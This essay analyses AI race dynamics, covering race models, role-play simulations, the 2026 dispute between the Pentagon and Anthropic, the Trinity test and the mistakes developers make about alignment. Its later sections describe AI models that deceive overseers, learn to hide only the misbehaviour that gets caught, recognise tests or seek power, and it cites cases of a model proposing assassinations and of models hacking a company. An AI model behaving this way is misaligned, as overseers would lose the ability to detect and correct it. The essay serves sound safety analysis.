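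In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, *x*. More capable teams choose to be safer because they expect to win without taking big risks.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Overall chance of disaster | Holds while *µ* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *µ* / (*en*) | 1 − *µ* / (*en*) | *en* |
| Its own capability | *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *µn* / [(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] | *en* − *e* + 1 |
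| Everyone's capability | Δ / *e* | 1 − *µ* / [*e*(*n* + 1)] | *e* |

For larger values of *µ*, the risk is zero if the teams know nothing. In the other two cases some winners are completely safe, so the risk keeps falling as *µ* rises but never quite reaches zero. Putting numbers into the formulas, including the versions for large *µ*, gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
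|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More enmity increases the risk in every case, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

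More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that might already be ahead has a lot to lose by cutting corners. A leader that can see a rival just behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Teams that know everyone's capability are often in more danger than teams that know only their own, although the last row of the table shows that the reverse can happen when enmity and capability both matter little.

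These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure safety and capability on a common scale, and the model's race is far simpler than a real one, with a single winner and a single moment of danger. The teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking, so every disaster follows a deployment the team knew was risky. A real developer can only estimate the risk, and if its tests make it too optimistic, it will deploy even sooner. The model does show that teams that don't want a disaster could still knowingly run a large risk of one if the race is close and losing it is bad enough.

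### Luck, hidden progress and time

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Research is less predictable, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. A number, *m*, sets how much a lead improves a side's chance of winning. A side whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6 and 98% when *m* is 20.

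In the newer model, races generally become more dangerous as leads become more decisive. If cutting corners only slightly improves a developer's chance of winning, it usually isn't worth the risk. When luck matters a lot, it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, because a rival that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble. Openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy only when leads are very decisive. In one set of calculations, with an enmity of 0.9, this happens when *m* reaches 6. Too much information increased the danger in the older model partly because that model left out luck.

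Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's experiments are dangerous too, both sides take less care, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. This version seems closer to the situation of AI companies, which all run their own models whether or not they are ahead.

A big lead doesn't always make a race safe, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, a moderately hostile state that is behind won't use a risky technology until it has caught up. But according to the summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap raises the danger when hostility is high. A leading developer who expects a desperate rival to deploy something very unsafe would have a stronger reason to deploy first, and its lead would give it less time than *Racing to the Precipice* suggests.

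A race can also affect the risk long before anyone has a system ready to deploy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that researchers need AI systems to study and to help with their research. If companies develop AI twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems, and will have made less progress on safety by the time any given level of capability arrives. A's 30% risk may be the result of earlier racing. The replacement argument may persuade A once its system is finished, but it doesn't show that A was right to enter the race, or to speed it up at each earlier step.

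In some models from 2026, danger builds up as companies do research and threatens all of them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. They can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. The replacement argument is weaker here than in the two-developer example, because a firm that slows down removes some of the danger to itself, whatever its rival does. The paper also mentions a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that an industry spends more of its resources on speed when it splits into more companies, which fits the older finding about the number of teams.

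Companies will find it much harder to slow down together if they can't see who has slowed down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), companies see each other's internal capabilities only after a delay, when those capabilities are deployed, which is roughly true of real AI companies. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found that hidden capabilities make it harder to maintain a slower pace. In the example, A may need to believe there is a 70% chance that B has stopped, but it can only see that B hasn't released anything lately.

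### What people did in a simulated race

Few people in a race like this will calculate an equilibrium first. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the development of advanced AI, provides some evidence of how they might behave. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually, four teams play two governments and two technology companies. On each turn they choose policies and divide up their research effort, and they can keep these choices secret. They are racing towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys it, the facilitator rolls dice to decide whether it is safe.

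No team in these games delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost all of them. Many players also knew about the danger. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common.

The companies in the games also tended to spend time persuading governments that safety mattered while putting most of their own research into capabilities. They then hurried to fill in the missing safety work as the end approached, and some tried to get governments to pay for it. In a few games, the parties agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator would then ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected.

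This is fairly strong evidence that knowing about the risk doesn't prevent people from racing in a game, but weaker evidence about companies. A bad dice roll doesn't kill anyone in real life, and people who choose to play a game about transformative AI probably want to see it built. The game also has formal victory conditions, and several teams often reached the technology only on the final turn, when a team that held back had no later turn to wait for, whereas real developers can usually try again the next year.

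The study's three facilitators had helped design the game, and they decided the outcomes of many of the players' actions on the spot. They later wrote the paper from memory, having filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these sources of bias. Still, it is easy to remember whether a team ever chose to delay, and the facilitators' interpretation is unlikely to be the only reason they reported no delays.

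### Why drug companies don't race to the bottom

Competition may not always destroy safety. Carlsmith notes that pharmaceutical companies also compete and gain from being first, but they don't seem to be in a race to the bottom. He suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have kept minimum safety standards high enough. He adds that abstract models differ from "the concrete mess of social and political reality."

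Askell and colleagues question how valuable it is to be first. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and will know more about what customers and regulators want. AI development may also be a race with no finishing line, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of each other. Coming second in one year would then be only a setback, and enmity would be well below 0.8. Askell and colleagues say their own analysis covers the more pessimistic cases, in which being first is at least moderately valuable.

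They also point out that the people who make up companies mostly don't want to hurt anyone. But they expect the usual incentives for safety to be weaker for AI than for other products, since customers can't easily see its faults and outsiders may bear much of the harm. To make cooperation easier, they recommend joint safety research, more outside oversight, rewards for meeting safety standards, and correcting false beliefs about the race, because a company that wrongly thinks its rivals are reckless has a reason to become reckless itself.

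The drug industry shows that competition doesn't have to lead to disaster, but drug companies compete under rules, so it doesn't show that unregulated competition is safe. In most countries a company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed evidence from trials, so it gains little by rushing out a drug that would fail the review. It also knows that its competitors have to pass the same review, whereas company A had no such assurance about B. If a regulator forbade both companies to release any system with more than a 5% risk, B could no longer deploy at 40% while A waited, and A would have no reason to deploy at 30%.

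A regulator for AI would need to measure that risk, which is much harder than counting side effects in a clinical trial. It would also have to cover use inside the company as well as sales, and have authority over every serious competitor. A company whose main rival was in another country with weaker rules would be back in A's original position.

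## How does military pressure act on developers and states?

A company that loses a race may go bankrupt, but its managers can usually find other jobs. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive weapon may believe that its country's independence is at stake. In the earlier race model, such a government has an enmity close to 1. With an enmity of 0.9, it would rather deploy a system with a 90% risk of disaster than let its rival deploy one with a 5% risk. A company with an enmity of 0.2 would accept a risk of at most 24% in the same situation. A government could therefore care a lot about misalignment and still deploy, because it fears defeat almost as much as disaster.

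Secrecy makes this worse because nobody can test a rival's classified system the way a company can test a competitor's public model. Officials have to guess how far the rival has got and how careful it is, and they have good reason to assume the worst, since underestimating an enemy is usually the more dangerous mistake. A careful state would also struggle to prove it was careful, because showing its safety tests could reveal how its system works.

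Governments can also pressure a company in ways that a commercial rival can't. They are large customers, they write the regulations, and in wartime they can often compel firms to supply them. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president some power to do this even in peacetime. A developer that wants to delay deployment might therefore be unable to.

### The January 2026 memo

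On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth sent American military leaders a new AI strategy. Hegseth heads the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In the memo, he tells them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

This probably isn't an endorsement of knowingly deploying misaligned AI, though it looks like one to someone who worries about AI takeover. Hegseth doesn't define "alignment", and he never mentions losing control of AI. Elsewhere in the memo he uses the word in its ordinary office sense, as when he requires existing AI policies to align with his instructions. The sentence comes under the heading "Speed Wins", and the next one orders officials to measure how quickly projects deploy. He may have meant that projects shouldn't wait until every office agrees. He may also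 have meant models that don't quite do what their users want, which is closer to how AI companies use the word.

If Hegseth did mean AI models, his ranking of the risks is reasonable for some of them. One of his projects gives chatbots to the department's three million staff, and an office that waits a year for a better chatbot may lose more than it would from a few bad summaries. But another project develops AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A mistake there could do far more harm. He applies the same ranking to both projects, without estimating either risk or saying how much danger would make him slow down.

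His instructions probably matter more than what he meant by one word. He wants the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and he tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war." He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove where they slow experiments and deployment. He also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law.

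This leaves less time to find out whether a system is misaligned. An officer who deployed a misaligned model after a shortened review might believe it was safe, so the memo seems more likely to lead officers to deploy such models by mistake than knowingly. The developer would presumably have tested the model before releasing it to the public, but those tests might not cover the situations that arise in a war.

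Hegseth also ordered the department to add "any lawful use" wording to its AI contracts within 180 days, which escalated an existing dispute with Anthropic.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to lift all its restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic agreed to lift most of them but kept the two that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see directly how the department used Claude and had no technical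 means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military contractors, or might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

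Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused two days later. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, but his argument about fully autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence but that today's best models were not reliable enough to control them, and he offered to help the department improve them. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other implied that Claude was essential to national security.

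Anthropic was prepared to lose a large customer to keep its model out of a setting where it thought the model unsafe. That is the kind of sacrifice that makes a developer safety-conscious, although a weapon that mistakes a bus for a tank is incompetent rather than misaligned. In the same month, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development, and it was still willing to supply Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

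The department denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by the radio station WFMD, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the dispute was mainly about who should decide how the military may use the AI. The department had a reasonable point, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management, and a military that depends on a supplier doesn't want to argue about terms of use during a war. That would be a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic.

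At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department's formal letter arrived on 4 March. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Anthropic sued on 9 March. It filed in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

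The courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model. Right after the ban, the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic and told it "we are very close here."

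The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the military obtained vital AI technology "during an active military conflict." On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the Pentagon could still reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and authorised.

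The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling doesn't bind the rest of the government, and civilian agencies received a 40% discount on Claude in a deal announced in October, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

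Anthropic didn't give way to the pressure, though it told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A smaller company might not have survived that loss, and other companies will have noticed. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes an October court filing in which seventeen former officials argued that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could get it blacklisted. The officials were supporting Anthropic's request for a rehearing, and they were predicting what companies would do, not reporting that any had dropped a safeguard.

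As in the replacement argument, Anthropic's refusal may also have done little to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, since Hegseth could turn to other suppliers. But the military found Claude hard to replace quickly. A Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* described Claude as "deeply embedded" in military systems. A month after the ban, the Pentagon was still using it in a bombing campaign in Iran. A government that discovered during a war that such a system was misaligned might find it very hard to switch off.

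### Holding releases back without slowing down

Governments sometimes slow AI developers down. In June 2026, the US government imposed an export control order on Anthropic's models, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. So officials who see a danger can hold back a leading American company even during a race with China.

However, both cases concerned misuse and security rather than misalignment. A government that wants to win a race has an obvious reason to keep a powerful hacking tool away from criminals and foreign armies, and doing so may even protect its lead. A misaligned system would be dangerous in the government's own hands too. Restricting a release doesn't necessarily stop the developer or the government from using the model internally. The cases show that a government can delay a release, but not that it would give up a system it wanted for itself.

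Trump opposes a general slowdown. In September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were urging caution, he promised never to "stifle" AI and said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". This makes a unilateral American pause unlikely while he is president, unless the companies choose one themselves.

Chinese officials have talked about brakes more favourably. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. He also warned against disorderly competition between countries. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. A safety framework backed by the Chinese government and published the same year lists loss of human control as a risk of AI. In September 2026, China agreed to an official dialogue with the United States about AI.

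This is weak evidence about what China would do. A country that thinks it is behind has a good reason to recommend restraint to the leader, and China is building AI into its armed forces. But American officials can't safely assume that their Chinese counterparts have never thought about losing control of AI. Someone needs to check whether China is reckless if the American case for racing depends on it.

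### Should a country race?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage. He cites the 1991 Gulf War as a hint of what a technological lead can do. An American-led coalition with much more modern weapons defeated a large Iraqi army in about a hundred hours of ground fighting. He argues that if an authoritarian state got superintelligence first, free countries might never recover.

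Aschenbrenner takes misalignment seriously and thinks a large lead would make it easier to deal with. Suppose a finished system has a 30% risk of disaster and safety work halves the remaining risk every year. A country two years ahead could reduce the risk to 7.5% before its rival caught up, while a country two months ahead could only reduce it to about 27%. He wants the United States to build up its lead by protecting its laboratories from spies and eventually running a government project. Once China could see that it was going to lose, the United States could offer it a deal.

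This proposal works only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety, and the Intelligence Rising games suggest that it might not. China might also respond to an American sprint with its own, which could leave both countries with less time and the same gap between them. Protecting laboratories from theft is the best part of the proposal, because it could preserve a lead without making anyone go faster.

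In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, its rivals would have a strong motive to attack before the country finished building it. If the country avoided a war, it could still lose control of a system built in a hurry. And if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system might have enough power to end democracy at home. Even if the country had an 80% chance of surviving each of these three dangers, its chance of surviving all of them would be only 51%.

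Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each country would prefer that nobody raced, but will race if it expects the other to, as in the two-developer example with an enmity of 0.4. If they are right, an agreement would be much easier, since neither side would want to break one it expected the other to keep.

This argument is weakest in assuming that governments understand the danger. A leader who thinks AI will be easy to control sees mostly the benefits of winning, and for that leader the game may still be a prisoner's dilemma. In his memo, Hegseth treats military AI as a race and doesn't mention losing control of it, which is not encouraging. Each country would also need a way to check that the other had stopped, and secrecy makes that difficult.

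*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies less on trust. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect rival states to sabotage any project that seems close to giving one country dominance. A state might start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and in an extreme case might bomb a data centre. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and recommend that governments use it as a deterrent. They also oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because China would notice it and might well respond.

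If the threat of sabotage is credible, a country gains less by rushing, since its rival can stop it before it wins. But the rival has to know when to act. A nuclear missile launch is hard to miss, whereas a dangerous step in AI research might look like routine data-centre work from outside. Deterrence fails if states act too late, but acting too early could start a war over a harmless project. Sabotage might buy time for safety work, but it does nothing to align the system, and a government that expects it might hide its project, making the project's safety harder to check.

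### The Trinity test

People have had to weigh defeat in war against the end of the world before. On 16 July 1945, scientists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, tested the first one at the Trinity site in New Mexico. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had asked whether such a bomb might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the reaction sustained itself, it could burn the whole atmosphere.

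Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, was worried enough to travel to Michigan to discuss this with Arthur Compton, another of the project's leaders. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalls agreeing that they must not build the bomb unless they could reliably rule out this danger. Even in the middle of a world war, Compton thought it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

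In an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton appears to have said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculations showed it was slightly less. Under the formula for a developer with no rival, that limit means treating the loss as about 333,000 times as bad as the gain is good. If an AI developer accepted a 1% risk of disaster, that risk would be more than 3,000 times Compton's limit.

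But the figure of three in a million may not be real. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, rejected it in 1976 after another writer repeated it. He said there had never been any such probability, because igniting the atmosphere was impossible. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the physics in a report dated August 1946, a year after the test. They compared how fast the reaction would produce energy with how fast it would lose it, and concluded that it would not spread. They did not estimate a probability and compare it with a limit. Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or he may have been putting a number on his confidence in the physicists. So it is risky to cite three in a million as the standard the Manhattan Project applied.

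The better-documented part of the story partly supports the view that people who understand a danger won't simply ignore it and proceed. Even during a war, the scientists took an unlikely catastrophe seriously enough to calculate the risk. But they could base their calculations on physical laws, whereas an AI developer has no equation that predicts whether its system will seek power. A few people also settled the question in secret for everyone else on Earth.

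The race also continued after the original reason for it had gone. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test, but the United States was still at war with Japan, and the project had gained its own momentum.

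*Probing the Improbable* (Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, 2010) argues that even a very low calculated risk depends on the calculation being right. If the argument for safety has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and such a mistake would bring a 1% chance of disaster, that alone adds a risk of ten in a million, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but in 1954 scientists at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, and it released about 15 million. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

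## How can a developer misunderstand what alignment requires?

The scientists behind Castle Bravo were wrong about what one form of lithium would do inside the bomb, and weighing it more carefully wouldn't have helped. Similarly, an AI developer may record its system's behaviour accurately and still release something dangerous because it misunderstands what makes a system safe. Four mistakes of this kind are easy to make.

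### Useful systems with other aims

A developer may mistakenly assume that a system which does good work must be aligned. The assumption is partly right, because alignment can make a system more useful. Carlsmith points out that GPT-3 seemed to know a lot of basic medicine but was a poor adviser, partly because OpenAI had trained it to predict text and not to help anyone. Better alignment would have made its knowledge more useful.

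But a system can do good work for reasons of its own. Carlsmith describes a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. Bob does the job because the client pays him, keeps him away from the company's bank account, and would probably catch him if he stole. The client doesn't need to change what Bob wants. But the arrangement might fail if Bob became a brilliant hacker. The client couldn't have predicted that failure from his excellent work up to then.

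Carlsmith's clever chimpanzees, which work for food, are in Bob's position. They may cooperate sincerely at first. People then give them more and more kinds of work, and each new use seems reasonable because the last one went well. But sooner or later, some of the chimps find a way to get the food without doing the work.

A more useful system can even be further from what its developer wants. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in AI and named them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI ever meant to release that version.

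### Knowing what people want

Developers make a second mistake if they take a model's understanding of human wishes as a sign that it wants to fulfil them. Carlsmith expects capable systems to learn what people want in any case, since this makes them more capable. The difficulty is getting them to pursue what people want for its own sake. Suppose someone trains agents to collect bananas in a world where they have to predict human behaviour. The agents might come to understand "aligned behaviour" better than their trainers do, and behave that way whenever it earned them bananas, while still caring only about bananas.

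Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a more familiar example in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He called social media feeds misaligned AI because they predict well what will keep people scrolling but work against what those people want in the long run.

Older writing on AI risk tended to blur this point because it often described machines that took orders too literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everybody tumours to test drugs on them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) put this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It refused to consider the plan, replying that the goal was to save lives and not to cause needless harm.

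Thorstad is right that a capable language model is unlikely to misread an order as badly as Russell's machine does. But a model's answers in conversation are better evidence of what it understands than of what it would do during a task that rewarded something else. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could presumably have explained why companies object to being hacked.

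Understanding and motive might still be connected, because a language model learns from the writing of people who mostly care about one another, and it may pick up some of that caring along with the knowledge. A developer who argues this isn't confused, but needs evidence about the model's motives as well as its knowledge.

### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

In an example of Carlsmith's, a developer trains a system to find its way out of mazes, and every exit in training has a green arrow beside it. The system may learn to look for green arrows rather than exits, in which case it will walk past the exit if someone moves the arrow. The developer accurately recorded that the system left every maze in training, but mistakenly concluded from this that it was trying to leave.

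Carlsmith mentions a similar result in an evolution experiment by David Ackley and Michael Littman. Their simulated creatures could hide from predators in trees, and those that liked trees survived to reproduce. The creatures became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them.

Thorstad replies that examples like these come from very simple systems. One agent trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys without opening the chests, but any current language model can explain why that is a silly way to play. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as developers train systems in a wider range of situations. This seems right for most situations, and training on a few mazes with the arrow in the wrong place would probably fix the maze system.

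It is harder to see how a developer could test a system in the situation that matters most, where it has a real chance to take power and keep it. The system may recognise a staged chance as a test, while a genuine one would create the risk the developer wanted to study. As Carlsmith notes, releasing a system usually gives it more influence than it had before, so release itself puts the system in an unfamiliar situation.

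### Symptoms and causes

A developer that catches its model misbehaving can train it to stop. Carlsmith warns that this may cover up the behaviour without changing the aim behind it. If trainers punish a model for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can catch.

Suppose that a model tells 100 lies a week and its overseers catch 80 of them. Training against those 80 might make the model honest, or it might remove only the kinds of lie that overseers catch, leaving the other 20. In both cases the overseers would see the number of lies they catch fall from 80 a week to zero, so a developer would be wrong to treat that drop as proof that the problem is solved.

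Training an AI on human approval can cause the same problem. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects by earning the approval of human judges. It instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping.

Developers may be more tempted to make this mistake as models improve. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to get better at predicting which misbehaviour people will notice, whether or not their aims improve. If an older model tried to deceive its overseers and a newer one doesn't appear to, the newer one may only have learned when it would get caught. The developer may instead decide that the older model wasn't clever enough to see that deception was wrong.

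Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been lucky with "Sydney", the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023, which became notorious for threatening users. Microsoft could apparently have used existing techniques to make it better behaved. Those techniques might not have worked on more capable systems, so a polite Sydney could have reassured people too much. The actual Sydney drew attention to alignment while doing little harm. A developer that makes a model behave better loses some evidence about how well its methods work, though this is no reason to leave chatbots rude.

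### The dangerous valley

All four mistakes are easier to make about a system that mostly behaves well, which is also the kind that developers want to release.

Partial progress on alignment can make the world less safe. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem. A very badly aligned system is too risky for even a selfish developer to release, and a very well aligned one is safe to release. Some systems in between are safe enough that releasing them is worth the risk for the developer, but not for everyone else.

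The table uses the earlier example to show how deep the valley can be. The developer collects a tenth of the gain and counts a thousandth of the loss, so it accepts a risk of up to 9%, although the world would want it to stop at 0.1%. The table puts the world's gain from a safe system at 1 and its loss from a disaster at 1,000.

| Risk of disaster | Value of release to the developer | Does it release? | Expected result for the world |
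|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.45 | No | 0 |
| 5% | +0.045 | Yes | −49 |
| 1% | +0.089 | Yes | −9 |
| 0.05% | +0.099 | Yes | +0.5 |

Safety research that cuts the risk from 50% to 5% does a great deal of harm here because it leads the developer to release the system, though any further reduction in the risk helps.

The argument depends partly on the assumption that an unreleased system does no harm. Suppose the 50% system has a one in ten chance of escaping from the laboratory, and is just as dangerous if it does. The expected harm from keeping it would then be about 50 on the same scale, so cutting the risk to 5% would no longer make things worse. The argument also depends on the developer releasing the system as soon as it would benefit from doing so. A developer that loses little by waiting can cross the valley in the laboratory, but one with a rival close behind may not have time.

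If a safety-conscious developer gave full weight to everybody's gains and losses, its risk limit would be 0.1%, the same as the world's, and there would be no valley. But Guest and colleagues assume that the developer has a reasonably accurate idea of the risk, and they note that it could also enter the valley unwittingly. Even a perfectly public-spirited developer that underestimated the risk a hundredfold would mistake a 5% risk for a 0.05% one and release the system.

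Partial success at alignment makes such an underestimate more likely, because visible misbehaviour can disappear faster than the danger does. This seems to me the most worrying version of the argument, since better motives wouldn't fix it. Guest and colleagues recommend using outside auditors and keeping the ability to withdraw a system after release. They still expect alignment work to be very beneficial if developers and governments take precautions like these.

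### Thorstad's case against power-seeking

The valley matters much less if the remaining misalignment is harmless, and it may well be. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Misalignment would threaten everyone only if a system cared far too little about avoiding the disempowerment of humanity, or cared so much about something else that it outweighed that concern.

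He distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help many kinds of agent achieve their goals, that many of those agents will therefore pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He thinks writers on AI risk often argue for the mildest claim when they need to establish the most extreme one. For example, money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

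Some researchers have tried to prove that AI agents will tend to seek power. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, is roughly that an agent does better under most possible sets of goals if it keeps its options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or go into a room where it can settle in any of nine states. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will avoid shutting down nine times out of ten.

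Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with a "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 91 states, the agent will choose it 91 times out of 100. Either this trick would work, and the danger is easy to remove, or a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, and counting states is little help in predicting what it will do.

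The Dreamland reply is convincing against anyone who treats the theorem as proof that AI will seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that such theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, although what matters is what will happen given their choices. He also objects that the theorems describe agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to respond to reasons not to.

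That complaint works well against Russell's literal-minded machine but less well against a con artist, who knows the reasons and isn't moved by them. Thorstad accepts that knowing and caring are different, but says that anyone who expects a superintelligent system not to care has to argue for this. That is fair in a philosophical debate, but a developer deciding whether to release a system needs some reason to believe it is safe, and a gap in the argument for danger doesn't provide one. The bank example has the same weakness. Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because he has good values, but people disagree about whether training reliably gives an AI system good values.

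### Forty per cent or a tenth of one per cent

Thorstad also reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave his own probabilities for its six premises. Each figure in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1% |
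| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% |
| This grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 40% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% |
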